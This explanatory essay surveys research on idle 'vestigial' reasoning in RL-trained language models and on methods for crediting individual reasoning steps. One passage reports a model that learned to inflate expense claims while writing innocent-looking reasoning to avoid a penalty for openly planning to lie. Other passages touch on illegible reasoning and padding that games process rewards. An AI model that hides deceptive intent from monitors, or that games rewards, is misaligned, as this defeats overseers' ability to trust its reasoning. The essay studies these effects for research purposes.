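Caleb Biddulph argues in the essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that much of what reasoning models write plays no part in producing their answers. He now thinks that many patterns survive because they once accompanied success, though he had assumed that training would remove useless text. He compares these patterns to vestigial organs, which remain in the body after losing their function.

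His main example is a model that decides whether to approve loan applications. It earns a reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. At first the model gets some cases right by chance, and training strengthens whatever reasoning it wrote in those cases, even reasoning that never mentioned nationality. Meanwhile, the network's weights come to link nationality directly to the decision. Eventually the model can apply the rule in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). From then on, the written reasoning makes no difference to the reward.

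Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. Early on, chains of thought that mention nationality might lead to more right answers and so become more common. Once the model can find the answer without mentioning nationality, doing so no longer goes with a higher reward, and these chains of thought stop becoming more common. The model then tends to keep whatever mixture of styles it has. GRPO's formula contributes to this, because when every answer in a group is right, every reward equals the average and the rewards don't change the model.

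In their loan experiments, Andy Arditi and colleagues found evidence that correlation with right answers drives what these models write. They tried different hidden rules and measured how often the model mentioned the attribute the rule depended on. After training, the model tended to mention that attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with right answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones.

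Suppose the rule is to approve applicants whose net income is positive. Discussing income will usually lead the model to the right decision, so training strengthens that discussion. If the rule is instead to approve applicants whose net income is negative, discussing income in the ordinary way leads to the wrong decision. The model does better when it ignores income or discusses something else, such as the applicant's master's degree, so training strengthens talk of the degree even though it is irrelevant to the rule.

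### Loan decisions without the reasoning

Biddulph predicted that the fully trained loan model would make similar decisions if it could not reason first. Arditi tested this by starting the model's reply with the marker that opens its recommendation, which forced it to decide at once. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases. Without reasoning, it did so in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and in 81.3% under new instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

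Biddulph concludes that the network can do the work by itself most of the time, and he attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format. Changing the instructions recovered almost eight percentage points, which supports his explanation. But if guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept only about 48% of its advantage over guessing in one version and 63% in the other. The format could account for the lost advantage, or the reasoning could still have been helping.

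The test also removed both the content of the reasoning and the extra computation. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length would have helped separate their effects.

A commenter on the essay described a cleaner case. A model that filed expense claims earned more reward for claiming more money and was penalized for openly planning to lie in its reasoning. It learned to overclaim while writing innocent reasoning. The commenter found a simple mechanism in the network that, at the start of the answer, retrieved the numbers from the question and inflated them. The overclaiming continued even after the commenter deleted the reasoning. So far this is an informal report, and the commenter had failed to produce a similar result on a task that required planning.

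A model can handle a loan decision or an expense claim in one forward pass, but not a long proof. Biddulph expects some vestigial reasoning in harder tasks too. For instance, a model might be able to do five steps of a twenty-step proof in one pass but still write out all twenty.

### Would a length penalty remove it?

Another commenter objected that vestigial reasoning should mostly disappear if training penalised length and otherwise rewarded only the outcome. Some well-known models were trained without a length penalty, so their excess text may be weak evidence about models trained with one. Similarly, the photograph system learns to drop the contrast adjustment only if making it reduces the reward.

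Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work, although he noted that it would technically reward the process as well as the outcome. He advised against it because it would push the model to pack more meaning into fewer tokens, possibly in a form that people can't read, and because in the loan task it would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. He thinks leftover reasoning can still be informative, as fossils are, because it gives some idea of what the model used to consider in similar cases.

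These are reasons to keep the excess text, and they leave the commenter's main point standing.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

The loan experiment tested one model on one task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to track the role of reasoning during training on 40 tasks.

The first is the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the chain of thought off after each token and make the model answer at that point. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives its original answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

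causal importance = the average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over every k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and is 0 when they are equal. Suppose the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second half. The divergence is then 0.53 bits for each token in the first half and 0 for each token in the second, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability stays the same throughout, the score is 0.

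A score can also be low because the model reaches its answer early. If it does so in the first tenth of the reasoning, and that tenth is essential, the score is only about 0.05. Low causal importance therefore means that most of the text made little difference, but a short passage at the start may still have been useful.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether an outside reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. Yu and colleagues remove any explicit statement of the answer and give the rest to a separate language model. That model works out an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

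A model's explanation can be clear without affecting its answer, for example if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the explanation. A vague explanation might still affect the answer in a way that no reader could reconstruct.

### What happened over 40 tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes sudoku, matrix manipulation and geometry. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions but not with RLVR. For each task, Yu and colleagues trained it by GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the answer.

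Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The reasoning often shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the problem. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, one model's reasoning ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model again on each task without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average about five percentage points less accurate than the model that answered directly. On tasks where either measure was high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The result on the low-scoring tasks is stronger evidence of idle reasoning than a low causal importance score alone, because it rules out a useful passage at the start of the reasoning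 as the main source of the accuracy.

Causal importance and sufficiency reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but both tended to fall when the gains were smaller. The 50-point mark is probably not a sharp boundary. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A likely explanation is that the model could learn the easier puzzles without reasoning but needed better reasoning to make large gains on the mathematics problems.

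Tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterwards, and the link between the values before and after training was stronger for sufficiency. A model whose reasoning is vague at the start produces few examples of better reasoning for an outcome reward to strengthen.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making the reasoning matter. One was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen almost to zero and collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then gave it the same outcome-based training as before.

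| Example solutions | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Examples also raised accuracy, which levelled off at about 0.3 without them and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but without examples the outcome reward had not trained the model to reason in a way that helped.

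The other remedy, which needs no example solutions, was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Adding either measure generally raised both. Accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed, and sufficiency still improved. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model was almost always wrong at the start.

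Raising the causal importance of the written steps without improving accuracy is a mixed result. The answer depends more on the steps, so they are a better guide to how the model reached it. But a reward for causal importance also encourages the model to delay an answer it could have given immediately.

The study used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. At 7 billion, more tasks ended with high sufficiency, although the reasoning on some still had almost no causal importance. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a similar problem in larger models. Weiyan Shi and colleagues studied leading open models from 2025 and found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Researchers on both sides of the debate told the magazine that negative findings may not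 apply to the newest commercial models. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish those models' raw reasoning.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some models write reasoning that looks even less useful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that several, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote the final answer in clear prose. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among similarly trained models, the reasoning of larger ones tended to be harder to read.

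The illegible text in the models' reasoning may help them reach the answer. When the researchers made the models answer from only the legible part, accuracy fell by 53%. The illegible text was also more common on harder questions, where extra reasoning would be most useful. Credit assignment could produce such text even if it were useless, because a long attempt at a hard problem may wander into nonsense and still succeed, and GRPO then strengthens the nonsense along with everything else. But in that case, deleting the text should not have reduced accuracy.

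This is good evidence that not all such text is idle, but it doesn't show that the text carries a hidden meaning. Each additional token gives the network another forward pass before it must answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper by William Merrill and colleagues in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. A passage can therefore contribute to the reward even if its words mean nothing. Part of the loss could also come from forcing the models to answer from reasoning that stopped abruptly, as in the loan experiment.

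In a related experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch on problems with formally checkable steps. Some networks learned from correct steps, and others learned from steps that belonged to unrelated problems, with otherwise similar training. Both groups did about equally well, and both did much better than networks that learned from solutions alone. Further training by GRPO raised accuracy without making the steps any more valid.

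Meta found that training sometimes reinforced gibberish in its Code World Model, a system it uses to study how language models write and understand code. According to the technical report, *CWM* (2025), gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in training. It can increase again later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in software engineering tasks. Credit assignment is hard in these tasks because one reward at the end may have to cover 128 rounds of interaction and about 131,000 tokens.

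Meta stopped the gibberish from increasing by discarding any attempt that contained a token both rare in the vocabulary and very improbable at that point in the text. Meta did not report whether the gibberish had helped the successful attempts. It may have had no effect, or it may have helped in the way that dots can.

As a further precaution, the team removed every mathematics problem that the model solved in all 32 of 32 attempts without reasoning. This avoided wasted computation and reduced the risk of strengthening faulty reasoning that happened to precede a memorised answer. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this filter is sensible, since reasoning lost its importance mainly on tasks the model could learn without it.

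### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct counterargument. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. If α is larger than β, rewarding right answers will strengthen correct reasoning on average, even though no one checks the reasoning.

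Their proof follows from GRPO's formula. Let c be the proportion of answers with correct reasoning, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of answers, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ.

The average advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning whenever correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often. Suppose 40% of a model's answers contain correct reasoning, which leads to a right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the average advantage is about +0.51 for correct reasoning and −0.34 for flawed reasoning.

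Individual answers can still get the wrong credit. Flawed reasoning gets an advantage of +0.72 when it reaches a right answer, the same as correct reasoning, and −1.39 when it reaches a wrong one. Its average advantage is negative only because the two outcomes are equally common. The argument therefore relies on averaging over many attempts, as policy-gradient methods generally do.

It also relies on α being larger than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They accept that this can fail if a model has learned a faulty habit that happens to give right answers, in which case training would strengthen the habit. The loan rule about negative income is an extreme case, because sensible reasoning about income leads to the wrong decision.

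Even when the assumption holds, the theorem does not imply that idle steps will disappear. It compares correct reasoning with flawed reasoning, and a harmless remark doesn't make correct reasoning flawed. If correct reasoning succeeds 90% of the time with or without the remark, its average advantage is the same in both cases. Wen and colleagues use a version of their argument to explain why reasoning gets longer. If long reasoning succeeds more often than short reasoning, training will make long reasoning more common, and the model may then write more than it needs to on simple problems.

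### Evidence from competition mathematics

Researchers often score a model by whether at least one of K attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. RLVR training improves the score for a single attempt, but if K is large enough, the untrained model often catches up. Some researchers concluded that training only makes existing solutions more common and adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers were lucky, so they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too.

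They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a method similar to GRPO, using problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times, and they checked some of its judgements by hand. Under the stricter score, the trained model scored higher for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the original model's training data.

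The team also repeated the training to see when the improvement began. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onwards. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward does little to correct these flaws once every answer in a group is right.

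The improvement was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set that included many physics questions. The judge could also make mistakes, and the study covered only mathematics.

These results conflict less with those of Yu and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Wen and colleagues asked whether the reasoning was correct, while Yu and colleagues asked whether the answer depended on it and whether a reader could use it. The models also differed about tenfold in size. On hard mathematics, where the two studies are most similar, both found that outcome rewards improved the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found the most idle text on puzzles that the model could learn to answer directly.

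### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards unrelated to its answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Training with genuine rewards raised it by 29.1 points. If the answer reward works by favouring sound reasoning, random rewards should produce no improvement.

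Training also made this model write its reasoning as computer code more often, from 65% of answers to over 90%, although it can't run the code. Its answers tend to be more accurate when they include code, so a random reward could raise the score by making code more common. Llama and OLMo models lack this helpful tendency, and random rewards often failed to improve them.

Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of this habit to GRPO's limits on each update, a form of the caps described earlier. When a model trains several times on the same answers, the method stops pushing a token's probability further from its starting value once it has moved by a set fraction, typically 20%. For a token that starts at 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limits therefore block some decreases but no increases for such a token, and likely tokens tend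 to become more likely. For a token that starts at 0.01, the limits are 0.008 and 0.012, and both can take effect.

If this is right, it is a clear example of misplaced credit that more data would not remove. Writing in code made the model more accurate, but it had no effect on the random reward, so the reward gave no reason to strengthen it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems, and that training helped it recall the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test whose problems the model had not already seen, only genuine rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers in Qwen models that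 appear to switch them from reasoning to recall.

Others doubt that the limits have a large enough effect. *Checking the Checkers* gives a third explanation, based on how capable the model already is, because some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that under random rewards, the limits mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

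The size of the original gain is also in doubt. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and argue that most understated how well the models did before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, puts the starting accuracy at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. A gain of 21.4 points from the lower figure would take the model to 70.8%, only 6.5 points above the higher one. By the same calculation, genuine rewards would have added 14.2 points. These corrected gains are rough, because better testing might also raise the scores after training.

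Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families, with a random-reward run as a control. An improvement that also appears in the control can't be evidence that the reward selectively strengthened the useful steps.

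## Measuring what each step contributed

A control run with random rewards can show whether training favoured the useful steps in general, but not which steps those were. To measure what a single step contributed, researchers have to change that step and see what happens to the reward.

### The step and its alternative

The measurement works like this:

1. Restore the situation just before the step.
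2. Run the actual step, let the learner carry on to the end, and record the reward.
3. Restore the same situation, run an alternative step, let the learner carry on in the same way, and record the reward again.
4. Repeat this many times and average the difference.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and defines the quantity formally. In simplified notation, it is

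Δ = E[R(actual step) − R(alternative step)],

where R is the reward at the end of a run and E is the average over many runs from the same restored situation. The definition is incomplete until one also says where the alternative comes from, how the learner behaves afterwards and how the reward is calculated. Different choices can give different values of Δ for the same step.

In the photograph example, looking at the eyes contributed 0.4 compared with not looking, and 0.2 compared with the system's usual habit. The contribution also depends on what the system does next. Suppose it skips the eyes but can still look at them later, and does so 75% of the time. Its chance of giving the right name after skipping is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so looking straight away contributes only 0.1. This is the loss from skipping one step and otherwise behaving as usual. If the system has to answer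 immediately after skipping, it never sees the eyes, and looking contributes 0.4.

Using the same random numbers in both runs makes the comparison less noisy. Suppose the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each photograph, and gets the name right if the number is below its chance of success. If both runs use the same number, looking at the eyes changes the result in 40% of pairs, and adjusting the contrast never changes it. With separate numbers, runs with and without the contrast adjustment would give different results in 18% of pairs even though the adjustment does nothing, and these differences would only average out to 0. As Zhang notes, sharing random numbers can change the noise but not the quantity that the comparison measures. Sharing them is of limited use with language models, because once two texts differ, the same random numbers no longer produce comparable words.

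### Two glimpses of the same face

Removing one step at a time gives odd results when steps overlap. Suppose the system glimpses the eyes and then the mouth. If it has seen enough, it gives the right name and earns 1; otherwise it gives no name and earns 0. In some photographs either glimpse is enough, and in others it needs both.

| Glimpses taken | Reward if either is enough | Reward if both are needed |
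|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes only | 1 | 0 |
| Mouth only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When either glimpse is enough, removing one and keeping the other does not change the reward. Each glimpse therefore contributes 0, although the system would have failed if it had neither. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. When the system needs both glimpses, removing either one eliminates the whole reward, so each contributes 1 and the credits add up to twice the reward.

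The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids both results. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each step contributes. If either glimpse is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If the system needs both, these values are swapped. Each glimpse comes first in half of the orders, so it gets ½ in both cases.

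Zhang lists three properties of the Shapley value: the credits add up to the total reward, equal contributors get equal credit, and a step that never makes a difference gets none. The contrast adjustment would therefore correctly get 0.

Removal credit and Shapley credit suit different purposes. Removing a glimpse and measuring the reward shows whether the system can do without it. Suppose either of two glimpses is enough, and each carries a time penalty of 0.1. The system should then drop one, and removal credit supports this because a glimpse adds 0 when the other is present, which is less than its penalty. A Shapley credit of ½ would seem to justify keeping both. Each glimpse also gets a Shapley credit of ½ when both are needed, and dropping one would then be a serious mistake.

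Removal credit is valid only for one change at a time. An engineer who removed both glimpses because each had scored 0 would lose the whole reward. A learner that changes gradually is safer, because the credit changes along with its behaviour. Once it takes the mouth glimpse only 60% of the time, removing the eye glimpse lowers the average reward by 0.4.

The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed sum after the event, such as a bonus among the people who worked on a sale. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because n steps have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for 10 steps and more than a billion for 30. Zhang describes a method called SCAR that applies it to segments of a language model's answer and estimates it from a sample of combinations. The Shapley value is also hard to apply to written reasoning, because a later step may make no sense without the earlier one it refers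 to.

### What a written record leaves out

Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of a step's contribution if both runs start from the same situation and then follow the same rules. The situation includes everything that could affect the result, even things that do not appear in the text. For an agent that uses a computer, this means its files, its accounts and the current state of any website it is using. If the agent has already bought something, deleting the purchase from its transcript does not restore the earlier situation.

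Restoring the situation should be easier for a model that only writes text, but feeding the text back in may not reproduce the model's exact internal state when it stopped. Zhang cites evidence that this adds noise to estimates of credit, and recommends running identical copies several times to see how much their results differ.

A second result is that researchers who have only a record of the text, the actions and the rewards may be unable to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which photographs can illustrate.

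Suppose half of the photographs are dark and half are bright, but the record omits each photograph's brightness. The system brightens every dark photograph, leaves every bright one alone, and always gives the right name. Two worlds would produce this record. In world A, the system can't recognise anyone in a dark photograph without brightening it, and brightening doesn't harm the bright ones. In world B, dark photographs are already clear enough, and brightening would ruin the bright ones.

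| Photograph | What the system does | Result | Result of the other choice in world A | Result of the other choice in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Brightens it | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Bright | Leaves it alone | Right | Right | Wrong |

In world A, brightening every photograph would give an accuracy of 1 and brightening none would give 0.5, so brightening contributes +0.5. In world B the figures are reversed, so brightening contributes −0.5. The two worlds differ only in the last two columns, which the system never observes, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

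Recording how dark each photograph was would not solve the problem either, because the system never tries the other choice. Logged data can show what a step contributed only if the learner has made both choices in comparable situations and nothing missing from the record influenced both the choice and the result. Random choices would meet these conditions. If the system brightened a random half of all photographs, its accuracy would be 1 with brightening and 0.5 without in world A, and 0.5 with brightening and 1 without in world B.

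### Continuing from the middle of an answer

Language models that reason in text are relatively easy to restart from an intermediate step, and *VinePPO* (2024) used this to estimate each step's contribution. The model writes several new continuations from a given point in its answer, and the share that succeed estimates its chance of success from there. A step's credit is the change in that chance from just before the step to just after it.

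Suppose a model makes a mistake while calculating a percentage. The table compares the credit measured for each step with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The group's average reward is 0.5, and the calculation omits division by the standard deviation.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Measured credit | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the calculation correctly | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
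| Remarks on the history of percentages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Multiplies wrongly | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Gives the wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The measured credits add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. The slip gets most of the blame, the idle remark gets none, and the correct first step gets some credit. Each step is implicitly compared with what the model would usually write at that point, because the chance of success before the step averages over the model's usual choices.

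On several sets of mathematics problems, *VinePPO* consistently did better than both PPO, which relies on a second model's predictions, and methods without step-level credit. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the training set more closely.

The drawback is that this method needs many continuations. If the chance of success is about 0.5 and there are eight continuations on each side of a step, the typical error in the step's credit is 0.25, almost as large as the credit for the first step in the table. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations on each side. Training can tolerate noisy estimates, since unbiased errors average out over many answers, but even eight continuations at each step add up to about 800 for an answer with 100 steps. Agents require still more computation, because the program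 has to restore the agent's environment before each continuation.

### Choosing which steps to test

Most steps may not be worth testing. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. At each of 294 points in the agents' work on 70 questions, they had the agent choose its next action again several times, each time continuing with its most likely choices. The choice made almost no difference to the reward at more than half of the points, but at around 10% it mattered a great deal, with a standard deviation in the reward above 0.4. Choosing search terms and pages generally mattered more than reading results or writing the answer.

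That test takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, so Shen and colleagues look for points where the agent is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many actions. Entropy was clearly higher at the points where the choice of action mattered. During training, their method tries several actions at the most uncertain points, credits each with the change in average reward that follows, and ignores actions at points where it tried only one.

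With up to 32 actions per attempt, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with Shen and colleagues' method averaged 59.2 over seven sets of questions, compared with 57.4 when trained with GRPO. The method used 72% fewer actions to update the model but generated about 23% more, so it saved computation only in the updates. Shen and colleagues also tested removing parts of the method one at a time, using shorter attempts.

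| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.4 |
| Updates on all actions | 57.5 |
| Branches at random points | 56.2 |
| Uses the final reward instead of step-level credit | 52.9 |

Step-level credit mattered most. Ignoring unimportant actions also helps with the problem of idle operations. If an operation produces no updates, its own rewards can't make it drift, though updates to shared parameters could still change it.

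Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to contribution. If the photograph system adjusts the contrast half the time, it is as uncertain as it can be about a choice that makes no difference, and the method would waste continuations on it. The method might also never test a confident mistake, because the entropy there is low.

Another option is to use a second language model to pick out the steps that look important. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PROVER. A judge model compares one successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. To set the credit for those turns, the program restores the exact situations before and after them and runs eight continuations from each. If the continuations from the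 later situation succeed more often, the difference in success rate becomes a bonus for the selected turns.

Jung and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and question answering. The table gives average success rates for models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Training method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match PROVER's | 53.6% | 59.8% |
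| Continuations at fixed points in successful attempts | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Credit directly from a judge's verdicts | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra attempts alone did not help, so the gain probably came from how PROVER used them. Measuring credit at fixed points did not reliably help either, although Jung and colleagues had to simplify that method to make it practical to run. The reported margins of error come from repeated evaluations, so they may understate how much the results would vary between training runs.

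To test the judge's role, the researchers replaced the judge with random selection. On question answering, only 19.5% of the randomly selected segments earned a bonus, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of those that different judges chose. Random selection also led to worse results than the judge on all three tasks, and on shopping it did worse than GRPO.

PROVER generated 2.4% to 16.8% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. These figures understate the added training time, since each step took about 10% longer on household tasks and 62% longer on question answering.

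Counting only positive differences introduces a bias, which Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment is useless and the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after it. With eight continuations on each side, luck alone produces a positive difference about 40% of the time. The program discards the equally common negative differences, so the segment gets an average bonus of about 0.1. These bonuses would cancel if the judge were equally likely to pick whatever the agent did instead. But if the judge tends to rate a useless segment as important, it will pick that segment more often than the alternatives, and the segment will be strengthened.

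### When almost every attempt fails

Continuations are of little use on a problem that the model almost never solves, because the success rate is close to 0 before and after every step. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of groups of attempts at a set of olympiad-level problems contained no right answer at the start of training. With GRPO, such a group gives no training signal. The failed attempts may still contain a lot of correct work. In over 60% of those the researchers examined, the first error came after the 50th step.

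One method has the model compare its own failed attempt with a correct reference solution, find the first error and write a single corrected step. This is easier than solving the problem. The corrections were tested on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, with 32 new continuations from each of three starting points.

| Starting point | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
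|---|---|---|
| After the original error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After the model's correction | 1.56% | 80 |

The error's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. It reduced the chance of success by about 0.001 percentage points compared with what the model would usually write at that point, and by about 1.5 points compared with the correction. The first comparison isn't useful here because what the model usually writes generally fails too.

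Much of the benefit came from the reference solution. When the model had to write corrections without one, it solved 47 problems, with a success rate of 0.171%.

Yang and colleagues then kept only the corrections that had led to at least one right answer. They trained the model to imitate its original attempt up to the error, followed by the correction, and afterwards trained it with GRPO. Accuracy rose by nearly 14% on IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions, although the test used only 40 of them.

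Imitation locates the error well but does not assign credit among the steps before it, so the model learns to reproduce all of them, including any idle remarks. Leaving out the earlier steps reduced the number of problems solved by 40 out of 235, probably because a correction makes sense only after the steps that led up to it.

### Credit for sources that an agent used

A research agent may read far more than it can keep in its context. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's choices about what to keep to guide credit assignment. After each turn, the agent writes a short note labelled with that turn's number. When the context fills up, the agent keeps its three latest turns and up to eight earlier notes that it chooses.

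If the final answer is right and the attempt did better than the group average, credit goes to the notes the agent kept, the turns that produced them, the decisions to keep them, and everything the agent did after the last selection. Other turns get no credit. Steps in failed attempts get neither credit nor blame, because the agent may have misused a good source.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test that requires long searches, the method reached 43.4% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for GRPO and 36.1% for a method that kept a running summary. It also used 45 turns, compared with 63 for the summary method. Part of the improvement came from better memory, so Xie and colleagues also tested the same memory system with ordinary credit for every token. Accuracy fell and the searches became longer. On a range of other tasks, the average score fell from 40.2% to 35.6%.

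Measuring a step's contribution by whether the agent kept its note takes little compute because it needs no additional continuations, but keeping a note is not evidence that it helped. The agent may keep a note about an irrelevant page, or drop the note from a search that had ruled out a wrong answer.

The method also weakens the cancellation that protects ordinary policy-gradient learning, because a success without an idle search makes that search less likely only if the agent kept a note from whatever it did instead. An idle search that produces attractive notes could therefore keep becoming more likely, no matter how many attempts the learner makes.

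### Rewards for the step itself

Process rewards instead score each step on its own merits. Like the local reward for Charles's radio orders, they arrive early and contain less noise from the rest of the task. They also share its weakness, because a step can score well without helping to reach the final goal.

One common method trains a model, called a process reward model, to score steps of reasoning. Zhang argues that such models are a form of credit assignment, since they divide one final reward among many steps. The training labels can come from continuations. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step as correct if enough continuations from that point reach the right answer. Once trained, the model can score new steps without further continuations, but training it takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues note that one series of these models needed about three million attempts.

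A label of this kind measures how good the position is after a step, not how much the step changed it. In the percentage example, the model's chance of success was 0.8 both before and after the remark on history, so the remark contributed nothing but would probably be labelled correct. The same label would correctly identify the slip, which reduced the chance to 0.1. Such a judge can therefore be good at finding errors and still reward steps that contribute nothing.

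Adding up the scores makes this worse. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2. Five harmless extra steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 6.5 without correcting the weak step. Zhang describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum. The extra steps would leave the lowest score at 0.2, so PURE neither rewards nor penalizes this padding, and existing padding may remain.

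Designers can also write explicit rules for scoring steps. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, trained models to answer questions by querying a database. A query that is invalid or repeats an earlier one scores 0. Any other query scores

1 + (share of the correct result's cells that appear in the query's result).

Suppose the task is to find the three best-selling shops in March. A query that returns the entire table gets the maximum score of 2 because the output includes the names of those shops, even though the query does nothing to pick them out from the others. A query that checks the table's date format scores only 1 because it returns none of the right cells, though the model may need that information to write the next query correctly.

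Dai and colleagues anticipated the second problem. Their method averages a step's score with the value of the step after it, so if the next query is the last before the answer and scores 2, the date check's score rises to 1.5. The score of an unnecessary query in the same place would also rise to 1.5. The method also uses the final result. With this combination, average scores were 3.25 points higher than with GRPO for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 1.6 points higher for one with 30 billion. The models also made fewer redundant queries, so an imperfect process reward can still reduce idle steps overall.

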